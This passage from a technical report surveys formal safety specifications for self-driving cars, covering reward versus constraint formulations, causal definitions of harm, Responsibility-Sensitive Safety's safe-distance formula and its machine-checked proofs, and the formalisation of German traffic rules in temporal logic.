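Suppose a car receives 1 point for every second it saves and loses 10,000 points for a collision. A manoeuvre that saves 5 seconds with a collision risk of 0.0004 gains 5 points and loses 4 on average, so the car performs it. A specification that limits the collision risk of any manoeuvre to 0.0001 forbids this manoeuvre.

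The designer could increase the penalty. Above 12,500 points, the car no longer performs this manoeuvre, and at 50,000 points, a 5-second saving exactly offsets a risk of 0.0001, the limit. But under any fixed penalty, a large enough time saving can outweigh a risk above the limit. At 50,000 points, a manoeuvre that saves a minute at a risk of 0.001, ten times the limit, gains 60 points and loses only 50.

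Limits have weaknesses too. A car that obeys the 0.0001 limit has no reason to reduce its risk further, and a hundred manoeuvres at 0.00009 each add up to a risk of almost 1%. If engineers limit only the average risk of a journey, and the choice arises once per journey, the car could perform the forbidden manoeuvre at random on one journey in four, which brings the average down to exactly 0.0001. Engineers can prevent both problems by limiting the risk of each manoeuvre as it begins and the risk of the journey as a whole.

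Changing the numbers in a reward does not remove every difference between it and a specification. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove three results about rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They define a task as a ranking of all possible policies. Training rarely finds the best policy, so a reward must also rank imperfect ones correctly.

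The main result is that, for tasks with several objectives, one reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking follows from a weighted sum of the objectives. The ranking for "Save as much time as possible while keeping the risk below a limit" doesn't, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit. In the ranking that Skalse and Abate use for this kind of task, any time saving outweighs any reduction in risk among policies that meet the limit, and the reverse is true among policies that exceed it. A weighted sum always trades time against risk at the same rate, so it cannot produce this ranking.

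Many people would prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this caution by applying a curve to the total, so that each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward of this type can reproduce such a curve for every conceivable trajectory, at least if the discount factor is 0.5 or more, as it nearly always is in practice. If two rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, their totals can differ only by a constant and a change of scale, which rules out such a curve.

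Their last result covers requirements about what a system could do, such as "the car must always be able to stop before the crossing", which would close the speeding loophole in the formula above. For any one environment, some reward produces the right ranking. But no single reward works in all environments, because the states from which a car can stop differ between ice and a dry road. Skalse and Abate consider a separate reward for each environment unsatisfactory, since writing one requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is meant to do without. This objection is weaker in guaranteed safe AI, where a world model is available anyway and a verifier can use it to calculate the states from which the car can stop.

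Despite these theorems, a reward might still produce a safe car. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal. But the designer would have to find that reward, and training would have to find the optimal policy. Researchers have also developed learning algorithms that handle constraints directly instead of converting them into a reward.

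### Learning from a temporal-logic goal

Another approach is to train a system on the formula itself. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress, for example by recording how long ago a pedestrian stepped out. The program adds the automaton's state to the environment's state and rewards transitions that fit the formula. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the system on these rewards.

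Yang and colleagues proved that learning a policy from a formula can come with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee only for a narrow class of formulas. Under this guarantee, the system finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of trials that can be calculated in advance without knowing the environment's probabilities. The guarantee is possible if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. "No collision in the next minute" meets this condition, but "never a collision" and "eventually arrive" do not.

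This example uses the idea behind their proof. A car makes the same trip every day and can take either of two routes. One is perfectly safe, and the other has a small daily probability p of a crash, but the car doesn't know which is which. Over an unlimited number of days, the dangerous route is certain to cause a crash, so the choice of route determines whether the car ever crashes. If p is one in a million, 10,000 days of training have only about a 1% chance of including a crash. Without one, the car can only guess which route is safe. More training would help for this value of p, but for any amount of training, there is a p so small that the training would probably not include a crash.

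A time limit solves the problem. If the rule covers only the next 100 days, a wrong guess increases the chance of a crash by at most 100p. When p is too small to detect in training, that increase is negligible.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm can give this guarantee for safety specifications in general. They also showed that no translation of safety specifications into discounted rewards can ensure that a policy that is nearly optimal for the reward is also nearly optimal for the specification.

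Many published methods avoid the difficulty by changing the goal. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews several that train on a substitute with adjustable settings, which matches the original formula only as the settings approach a limit that no training run can reach. The translation from formula to substitute can also be faulty. The paper credits Sadigh and colleagues with the first such method, in 2014, and reports that Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to it in 2019. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) instead converts formulas into average rewards in a way that preserves the optimal policies. The theorem of Yang and colleagues still holds for this method because it applies to every learning algorithm.

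The theorem is less of an obstacle for cars than it sounds. Journeys end, so checking a rule about one hour of driving takes at most 36,000 steps. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows nothing about the environment's probabilities, but a world model provides at least some bounds on them. Learning may still take an enormous number of trials when the events that matter are rare, which is also why test mileage is so expensive.

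### Goals that a system can satisfy completely

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so they accept a reward function as a specification only if the total reward has an upper bound.

If a car's goal is "the further from pedestrians, the better", it can always improve its score by moving further away, even into the oncoming lane. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once someone optimizes for it. Under the rule "stay at least 1.5 metres away", a car gains nothing by moving beyond 1.5 metres. Robustness scores, which measure the margin by which a system satisfies or breaks a rule, can cause the same problem. Under a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, slowing down from 46 to 20 raises the score from 4 to 30. Engineers can avoid this by counting every positive margin as zero.

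A bounded objective also needs a threshold at which the system has done enough. The probability of a journey without a collision cannot exceed 1, but on a real road it never reaches 1, so a system that maximizes it can always gain a little more, perhaps by refusing to drive. A requirement such as "at least 0.9999" sets that threshold.

### Harm as a causal concept

Another problem with rules about collisions is that a car can be in a collision without having done anything wrong. One alternative is to require that the car cause no harm, but this needs a definition of harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) propose one in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, and Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, summarize it as a possible basis for safety specifications.

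The definition uses a causal model, in which equations describe how some variables determine others. Changing one variable and recalculating the rest shows what would have happened otherwise. Each outcome has a utility for the person concerned, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the model includes a default utility. An act harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default.
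2. The act, rather than some alternative act, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Suppose an ego car is travelling at 12 metres per second when someone steps out 20 metres ahead. If it started braking at 6 metres per second squared after half a second, it would stop in 18 metres. Instead, it waits one and a half seconds before braking and hits the person at 11 metres per second. With "uninjured" as the default, both conditions hold, so braking late harmed the person.

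Now suppose the person steps out only 5 metres ahead, and the car brakes immediately but still hits them at about 9 metres per second. Whether the car caused harm depends on which of its choices the modeller includes. If the model's only variable for the car is when it brakes, no alternative would have been better, so the braking caused no harm. If the model also includes the approach speed, the choice of speed did cause harm, because a car travelling at 6 metres per second would have stopped in 3 metres.

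The same is true when another driver runs into a stationary ego car from behind and is injured. If the ego car is hemmed in by traffic, it could not have prevented the injury, so it did not harm the driver. A simple "no collision" rule would have counted this as a violation. But suppose the ego car has stopped for a pedestrian and the road beyond is empty. Driving on would have prevented the driver's injury, so under the definition the ego car harmed that driver by stopping, even though stopping was right. To avoid this result, the modeller has to exclude unlawful alternatives or weigh the harm to the driver against the harm to the pedestrian.

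Beckers and colleagues do address cases in which the alternative would have been worse for the same person. In their example, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its passenger, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take control, so the car steers into a safety fence. This injures Bob, but less severely than doing nothing would have.

Their definition still counts this as harm, because it allows the modeller to hold other facts fixed when considering alternatives. Here the modeller can hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary car. If it hadn't steered into the fence either, Bob would have been unhurt. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a stricter category, "strict harm", which also requires that the alternative would not actually have made things worse. Steering into the fence was not strict harm if the only other option was to do nothing. Bob, however,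 claims that a warning would have been enough to swerve around the obstacle. If the model includes a warning as an option and Bob is right, the car did cause strict harm. The definition doesn't settle whether both conditions hold, but it makes clear that this is what the two sides disagree about.

### Who sets the default

Changing the default utility can change whether an action counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues compare a waiter in the United States, who can expect a tip, with one in a European country where tips are unusual. Leaving no tip harms only the American waiter, whose default utility includes the expected tip.

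Being uninjured is the obvious default for a pedestrian, but the default for passengers' time is more debatable. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure harm as the amount by which the outcome falls short of either the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. They imagine a car that can drive either at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident per trip, or at 80% of the limit, with half that risk. Arriving on time has a utility of 1, arriving late 0.9, and dying −1,000,000.

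If the default is arriving on time, driving slowly causes an expected harm of 0.1 per trip. Driving at the speed limit causes about 0.5, counting only the deaths that driving slowly would have prevented. Slow driving is less harmful, but in the example most people still prefer the faster car. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by treating the small probability of death as zero, since people tend to ignore such risks in everyday life. This may describe how people choose, but it is a poor basis for a safety specification, because a fleet that makes a million trips a day would cause one death a day at the speed limit and one every two days at the lower speed.

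Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and regard the room for disagreement as an advantage, but it also allows manipulation. If a manufacturer set the default to the outcome an average human driver would have caused, injuries that such a driver would also have caused would no longer count as harm. Existing standards differ on who decides what is safe. According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 26262 refers to society's moral concepts, while UL 4600 lets the author of a car's safety case define "safe". A public body seems the better choice to set the default for harm to pedestrians, who have no contract with the manufacturer and no say in its safety case.

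Calculating harm is also intractable in general, although Beckers and colleagues expect real models to have few enough variables to check every possibility. That is plausible when investigating one crash, but less so for a verifier that has to consider every moment of every possible journey. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition an appealing starting point but acknowledge that it would be hard to use in a complex world model.

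### When total risk goes down but some people's risk goes up

Public debate about self-driving cars often relies on one number, whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept this comparison as a necessary condition but argue that it is not sufficient. Elsewhere, they imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. With invented figures, this could look as follows:

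| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 200 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

Total harm falls sharply, but pedestrians, who gain little from the new cars, now face twice the risk. A European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommends that no category of road user face an increased risk, even if total harm falls.

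A total can also hide the source of an improvement. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars, entirely because of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The driving software could be making each car more dangerous without anyone noticing. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off.

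A formal specification can deal with shifted risk by setting several limits, such as limits on the probability of killing a pedestrian, the probability of killing an occupant, and the total. In the example, the automated cars would meet the limit on total deaths but exceed the one on pedestrian deaths. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which total risk is usually one. Other constraints need not involve risk. For instance, a car might have to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, whatever chance of a collision its software estimates.

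Separate limits protect only the groups that someone has listed. *Quantifying Harm* has the same restriction. It adds a penalty when the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount, but only for groups defined in the model in advance. Each limit also needs its own evidence. If pedestrians account for a fifth of all deaths, estimating their risk as precisely as the total risk takes about five times as many miles of driving.

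The strongest reason to hesitate over such limits is that they can lead to more deaths. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's observation that people may reject a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, although it saves 900 lives overall. A rule that no group's risk may rise would ban this car, and those 900 people would die. Koopman and Widen mostly argue that the public will not accept shifted risk, but that prediction does not show that the ban is right. A less drastic rule would let the risk to pedestrians rise by a small, agreed amount, which leaves the question of where to set the limit.

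In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman recommends making a car acceptable first and only then optimizing its safety or profitability. According to Skalse and Abate, a single reward cannot express this kind of task. Koopman's approach assumes that at least one policy satisfies every rule. When none does, engineers need a priority order to decide which rule the car should break.

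## The safe following distance worked through

Researchers have taken a specification for one car following another in a single lane from an informal idea to a machine-checked proof. The idea comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), whose first step is to drop the obvious rule, "never be in a collision".

### Why the rule is about blame

Suppose a car is in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If those cars close in, nothing the middle car does can prevent a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it, and they use this example to show that no driving policy can guarantee absolute safety. Any motorway with more than two lanes produces such situations, so a car that had to avoid them could not use these motorways.

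RSS instead requires that the car never cause an accident, and that it make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. This follows the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The law leaves the meaning of "reasonable" open, and RSS is one precise interpretation. The interpretation must also let the car drive usefully. For example, a rule against changing lanes whenever another driver would have to adjust their speed would be too strict, because the car would hardly ever change lanes in dense traffic.

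RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't hit another car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Prevent an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

Even the first rule has exceptions. If a car on a hill rolls backwards into the one behind it, most people would blame the car that rolled. The calculation below therefore assumes that neither car moves backwards.

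### Deriving the distance

Under RSS, the ego car is to blame for hitting the lead car if it followed too closely to stop in time, provided the lead car braked no harder than one could reasonably expect. How close is too close depends on six quantities:

- **v_r** and **v_f**, the speeds of the rear (ego) car and the front (lead) car
- **ρ**, the ego car's reaction time
- **a**, the ego car's maximum acceleration during that time
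- **b_min**, the braking that the ego car must at least achieve afterwards
- **b_max**, the hardest braking it has to expect from the lead car

The hybrid program for this scene, shown earlier, used A, b and B for the last three.

In the worst case, the lead car starts braking at b_max just as the ego car starts accelerating at a. The ego car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² metres before it reacts, and by then its speed is v_r + a·ρ. Braking from that speed takes another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) metres. Meanwhile, the lead car stops after v_f²/(2·b_max) metres. The gap must cover the difference:

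**d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)**

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the reaction time is 1 second, a is 2, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8 metres per second squared. The ego car covers 21 metres while reacting and 60.5 metres while braking from 22 metres per second. The lead car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 56.5 metres. If the ego car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, its braking distance rises to 80.7 metres and the safe distance to 76.7. The safe distance in the example at the start of this report was only 20 metres because the ego car did not accelerate while reacting and could brake as hard as the lead car.

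The formula compares only the points where the cars stop, so it would miss an earlier collision. The proof rules this out by assuming that b_min is less than b_max. While the ego car is slower than the lead car, the gap grows. Once their speeds are equal, the lead car slows faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

The higher b_max is, the further back the ego car must stay. With no limit on b_max, the ego car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and keep 81.5 metres away at this speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these values determine what one driver may assume about another.

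### The proper response

The lead car can make the gap unsafe by braking, so RSS also prescribes a proper response for the ego car. For the first ρ seconds after the gap becomes unsafe, the ego car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The lead car only has to avoid braking harder than b_max.

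Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, treats such a pair of condition and response as the basic unit of RSS. The response must be safe when started in any situation that meets the condition. The car can then determine whether it will be able to avoid a crash from present positions and speeds alone.

In traffic, the ego car works out its required response to each of the other cars separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the response to a car in the same lane never requires speeding up. If RSS also required the ego car to accelerate when another car approached fast from behind, that could conflict with braking for the car in front, and the ego car would have to consider all the cars together.

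RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and sideways, and whichever distance became unsafe last determines the response. Suppose a car in the next lane is 10 metres ahead of the ego car. The distance along the road is already unsafe, but this is harmless while both cars stay in their lanes. If the other car swerves into the ego car's lane, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the proper response is to stop moving sideways. The ego car isn't moving sideways, so the driver who swerved would be to blame for a crash. Under the fifth rule, the ego car must still brake or steer away if it can do so without breaking its duties towards anyone else.

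When two cars approach each other in one lane, both have to brake. With the values above, they need 163 metres between them.

### What the prover checked

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by hand that a car which always responds properly never hits the one in front. Strauss and Mitsch use KeYmaera X to prove the same for their hybrid program.

The program repeats its loop any number of times, so no one can check the runs one by one. The proof instead uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every pass through the loop. With position x₁ and speed v₁ for the ego car, and x₂ and v₂ for the lead car, the invariant is:

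**x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + v₁²/(2·b_min) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2·b_max)**

The second part requires that the ego car would stop no further along the road than the lead car if both started braking now, the ego car at b_min and the lead car at b_max.

In the example with a gap of 56.5 metres, the ego car's stopping point is initially 50 metres ahead of it and the lead car's is 81.5 metres ahead. One second of acceleration moves the ego car's stopping point forward by 31.5 metres, so the two coincide. Braking at b_min from then on keeps the ego car's stopping point there.

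The same reasoning shows why every pass through the loop preserves the order of the stopping points:

- **The lead car:** Braking at b_max leaves its stopping point unchanged, and anything gentler moves it forward.
- **The ego car, when the gap is unsafe:** Braking at b_min leaves its stopping point unchanged, and braking harder moves it back.
- **The ego car, when the gap is safe:** Its stopping point may move forward, but the safe distance includes enough room for ρ seconds of full acceleration, after which the controller must check the gap again.

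The cars also cannot touch on the way and then separate. If their bumpers met, x₁ would equal x₂, and the second part of the invariant would reduce to v₁²/b_min ≤ v₂²/b_max. Because b_min is less than b_max, either both cars would have stopped or the lead car would be moving faster than the ego car, so the ego car could not be driving into it.

The paper misprints two formulas. The safe distance contains ½·a instead of ½·a·ρ². This makes no difference when the reaction time ρ is 1 second, but with a reaction time of 2 seconds and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the printed distance is 3 metres too short. The printed invariant has v₁ in place of v₂, so it calculates the lead car's braking distance from the ego car's speed. A car doing 20 metres per second could satisfy this invariant 25 metres behind a stationary car, although it needs 50 metres to stop. A prover would have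 rejected both versions, so the mistakes are presumably only in the write-up.

A safety proof alone does not show that the distance is reasonable, since a rule to stay a kilometre back would also be safe. Strauss and Mitsch therefore also proved that with any gap smaller than d, the worst case described above ends in a collision. But d is the minimum only for the given limits. If the lead car were known to brake no harder than 6 metres per second squared, 48.2 metres would be enough.

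Strauss and Mitsch also proved both results for cars approaching each other. They left sideways movement for future work, because a car can switch from drifting left to drifting right without the intermediate stop that the other proofs rely on.

To get runnable software, Strauss and Mitsch chose one simple controller, proved that it makes only choices the hybrid program permits, and translated it into Python with a method they had also proved correct. The translation treats the computer's numbers as exact, so the guarantee does not cover rounding errors.

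The formula is older than RSS. Strauss and Mitsch point out that a 2012 paper on motorway traffic control used an equivalent one. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a safe distance but does not clearly define how large it is. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, by Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, provides a formal definition and a program that decides whether a car obeys it, with a machine-checked proof that the program is correct. The three intend the work as a specification for manufacturers and for checking planned paths while a car is driving. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) later published the proof in a public archive for the theorem prover Isabelle.

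### When brakes and roads vary

The proof treats b_min and b_max as fixed, but real braking depends on the car and the road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how this variation affects the formula. The paper was part of a joint project with Intel, then Mobileye's owner, to validate and improve RSS.

They first found that the formula can fail if the ego car has better brakes than the lead car, a case that the assumption about b_min and b_max excludes. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the ego car reacts after 1 second without accelerating. It can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the lead car only at 4. The ego car would stop in 45 metres and the lead car in 50, so the formula requires no gap. But the ego car gains 2 metres on the lead car during the reaction time and another 2 before slowing to the lead car's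 speed, so any initial gap below 4 metres ends in a crash while both cars are still moving. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case. Without it, an engineer could still satisfy the proof's assumption by treating the ego car's brakes as slightly worse than the lead car's, but the required gap would then be about 20 metres.

Road conditions can change the distance much more:

- **Slope:** Gravity works against the brakes on the way down. If the tyres can provide 4 metres per second squared on a level road, a 10% descent reduces this to about 3. The safe distance in the main example rises from 56.5 to 76.7 metres, or to about 73 if the slope weakens the lead car's braking too.
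- **Bends:** Turning uses some of the grip that braking needs. A car whose tyres can provide 8 metres per second squared in total has only about 4.4 left for braking when it takes a bend with a 60-metre radius at 20 metres per second.
- **Ice:** If both cars have only 1 metre per second squared of grip, they need 41 metres between them at that speed. If only the ego car is on ice and the lead car can still brake at 8, they need 216.

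The ice example shows that a difference in grip between the two cars can matter more than poor grip itself. Koopman and colleagues are particularly concerned about conditions that change during an emergency stop, such as when the lead car brakes on dry road and the ego car then reaches an icy patch. Both cars may have followed the rules until then.

How hard each car can brake is also uncertain. The ego car's brakes may have overheated or its tyres worn down, and the lead car may have better brakes or tyres than the manufacturer fitted. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, about 9.8 metres per second squared, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that every car on the road stays below that limit. In the main example, raising b_max from 8 to 9.8 adds only 4.6 metres to the safe distance, while lowering b_min from 4 to 3 adds 20. Overestimating the ego car's braking can therefore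 be more dangerous than underestimating the lead car's. Speed measurements can be wrong too, and overestimating the lead car's speed by 1 metre per second makes the calculated distance 2.6 metres too short.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already accounted for some of this by allowing the parameters to differ between human and automated drivers, and between dry roads and roads with water, ice or snow. This answers the objection that one set of numbers cannot suit every road, but the car still has to determine which set applies.

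Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, each with strict limits on conditions such as grip and slope. Engineers can then prove the car safe within each small domain, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right one. This makes clear that engineers have to measure how often a car classifies a road as dry when it is not. Koopman and colleagues prefer this approach to putting probability distributions into the formula, which would give up much of the benefit of a proof.

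### Compared with how people drive

Many drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front, and some driver-assistance systems use the same rule. The table compares this rule with RSS when both cars travel at the same speed. The two RSS columns use the same acceleration and braking limits as the main example and differ only in reaction time. The values in the last column come from a 2020 study, cited by Hasuo, that used recordings of everyday driving to calibrate RSS for automated cars.

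| Speed | Two-second rule | RSS, ρ = 1 s | RSS, ρ = 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 20 m | 22.8 m | 10.9 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 40 m | 56.5 m | 34.1 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 60 m | 102.8 m | 69.9 m |

A driver who reacts within a second and stays two seconds behind the car ahead breaks the RSS rule at all three speeds. The driver could still avoid a crash if the lead car braked hard, because Hasuo describes b_min as the hardest *comfortable* braking, and most drivers can brake harder in an emergency. At 20 metres per second and 40 metres back, braking at 5.5 instead of 4 metres per second squared would be enough to avoid a crash even in the worst case.

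The gap also affects how much traffic a road can carry. If cars are 4.5 metres long and travel at 20 metres per second, a lane can carry about 1,180 cars an hour at the RSS distance for a one-second reaction time, 1,620 under the two-second rule and 1,870 at the RSS distance for a 0.3-second reaction time. The practical case for RSS therefore depends mostly on automated cars reacting much faster than people. Other researchers have studied this trade-off. Koopman and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of traffic flow that compared RSS with human drivers, and Strauss and Mitsch cite a 2021 study of RSS parameters on German motorways.

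### Reaching a goal and crossing a junction

Suppose a car has to pull over at a particular spot on the hard shoulder, two lanes away. If it only brakes whenever a gap becomes unsafe, it may never reach the shoulder. Hasuo and colleagues therefore developed goal-aware RSS, which *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) summarizes. The method divides the journey into stages, such as single lane changes, then works backwards from the goal to find the conditions that must hold before each stage begins.

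The guarantee of reaching the goal applies only if the surrounding cars keep a constant speed. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) adds a fallback for when they do not. An ordinary planner, which may be too complex to verify, drives while the goal-aware conditions hold with some margin. If those conditions are about to fail, a goal-aware controller takes over. If another car then changes speed, a third controller gives up the goal and applies the basic RSS rule to avoid collisions. Eberhart and colleagues proved that the combination never causes a collision, assuming that nobody runs into the ego car from behind.

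They tested it in simulation with a prototype planner from Mazda. No run ended in a collision, and the ego car always reached its stopping place when the other cars did not brake. In one run, another car braked for half a second while the ego car was accelerating to change lanes. The basic rule made the ego car brake, and the goal-aware controller then completed the original manoeuvre. When the other car braked for two seconds, the goal-aware controller chose a different gap and still reached the stopping place.

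Junctions need their own rules. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) reports that other researchers found a simulated car behaving dangerously at a junction even with an RSS software library as a safeguard. The paper attributes this to the library using essentially the car-following rule.

Haydon and colleagues wrote a program that derives the missing condition. In their scene, traffic drives on the left, and the ego car turns right across the path of an oncoming car. They model each car separately, combine the models, and mark as unsafe every state in which both cars are in the area where their paths cross. The program then works backwards to find starting positions and speeds from which the ego car can brake without reaching an unsafe state. The calculation took a couple of minutes, with a few simple hints from the researchers.

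They tested the condition on 2,916 starting situations, running eight simulations of each. The oncoming car accelerated at a different constant rate in each run until it detected the ego car in its path and braked.

| Starting situations | Collision in at least one run | No collision |
|---|---|---|
| Condition met | 0 | 2,296 |
| Condition not met | 558 | 62 |

When the condition was not met, there was a real danger in 90% of cases, so the rule is not overly cautious. The true figure may be higher, since eight runs cannot include everything the oncoming driver might do. Because the simulated cars had the same braking limits and reaction times as the model, the zero suggests that the program derived the condition correctly, but not that real drivers brake when a car turns in front of them. The results cover only one response, braking as hard as possible. In some of the 558 dangerous situations,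 the ego car might have escaped by accelerating out of the junction.

### Where RSS is in use

Koopman and colleagues report that by 2019 Intel and Mobileye were using RSS in their test fleet of fully automated cars. Hasuo lists several other uses as of 2022. Developers can run the RSS software library alongside driving simulators, and researchers score recorded drives by how far each gap is above or below the safe distance. Investigators could also use the rules to decide who was to blame for a crash. Supporters have also promoted RSS in standards work, particularly for IEEE 2846, the standard on foreseeable behaviour.

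Hasuo sees two obstacles to proving that a complete driving system follows RSS. The planning software is too complex to verify, and each type of traffic situation needs its own rule and proof. A fallback controller like the one Eberhart and colleagues built avoids the first problem, because the proof does not depend on how the main planner works. It helps only partly with the second, because the planner runs without the fallback in situations that have no rule.

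The same arrangement suits planners based on language models. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a planner whose driving decisions must pass a formal check. The check uses a safe-distance rule from German traffic law, which requires drivers to stay far enough back to stop even if the car ahead brakes suddenly. The developers put traffic rules in the check rather than in the language model's instructions because the model might misinterpret a rule written in ordinary language.

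## Turning traffic law into formal rules and ranking those that conflict

A car that keeps a proven safe distance can still break the law, because traffic codes contain many other rules. Legislators wrote those rules for people, so engineers have to turn them into statements about positions, speeds and times before a verifier can check whether a car follows them.

### One paragraph of German law

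Section 4(1) of the StVO, the German road traffic regulation, requires drivers as a rule to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. It also forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. Most people can apply these rules without trouble, but a program cannot evaluate "far enough", "suddenly" or "compelling".

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, formalised this paragraph and other German motorway rules in four steps. They collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, then rewrote each rule in more exact ordinary language that lawyers could check. Next, they chose predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at any given moment, such as "the other car is in the same lane". Finally, they combined the predicates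 into temporal-logic formulas. With shorter names, the one for following distance is:

**G ((same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3] (cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in)) → safe_distance)**

O[0,3] means "at some moment in the last three seconds" and P means "at the previous time step", so "cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in" is true only when a cut-in starts. The ego car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane, except during the three seconds after that vehicle starts to cut in. Without this exception, the ego car would break the rule whenever someone pulled into the gap in front of it.

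| Wording of the law | What the formula uses instead |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead | Any vehicle that shares a lane with the ego car and whose rear bumper is ahead of the ego car's front bumper |
| Brakes suddenly | Brakes at 10.5 metres per second squared |
| Far enough to stop | A gap that lets the ego car stop in time if it reacts after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 metres per second squared |
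| As a rule | Always, except for three seconds after a cut-in |

These numbers make the rule lenient. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), the required gap is 11.1 metres. The RSS distance for the same reaction time is 69.9 metres, mainly because it assumes the ego car brakes half as hard as the lead car. Manas and colleagues mention a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 54 metres. All three distances fit the law's wording, so whether a car obeys the law depends largely on numbers the law does not specify.

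The second half of the paragraph was harder to formalise. The formula replaces "compelling reason" with a comparison between the ego car's braking and that of the traffic ahead. If the lane ahead is empty, braking harder than 2 metres per second squared counts as unnecessary. If there is a vehicle ahead at a safe distance, the ego car may brake at most 2 metres per second squared harder than that vehicle. The formula covers only vehicles, so a driver who brakes hard for a deer breaks the rule. The printed definition also has an "if … then" where it should have an "and", which would classify every car that is not braking as braking unnecessarily. The software presumably used the right version, since almost everyone passed.

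### Testing the formulas on real drivers

Maierhofer and colleagues checked the motorway formulas against drone recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not obstruct the flow of traffic | 99.8% |
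| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| All evaluated rules together | 36.6% |

More than a third of drivers broke the distance rule even though its values were lenient. Differences in speed may explain some of this. A car doing 35 metres per second behind a lorry doing 22 needs a gap of about 49 metres under the formula, and a driver who is about to overtake may well come closer. The recordings cannot show whether the formula is stricter than a court would be or whether so many people really drive illegally. On a longer drive, even fewer drivers would avoid a violation. Every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and leaving a lane for emergency vehicles, but only because the situations they cover never arose.

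*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) applies the same approach to stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. Several of these rules depend on whether one driver endangers another. Under the formula, the ego car endangers another car within 15 metres if it is in that car's path and makes it brake at 1 metre per second squared or more. The ego car also endangers another car if it crosses that car's path less than a second before the other car arrives or less than half a second after the other car leaves.

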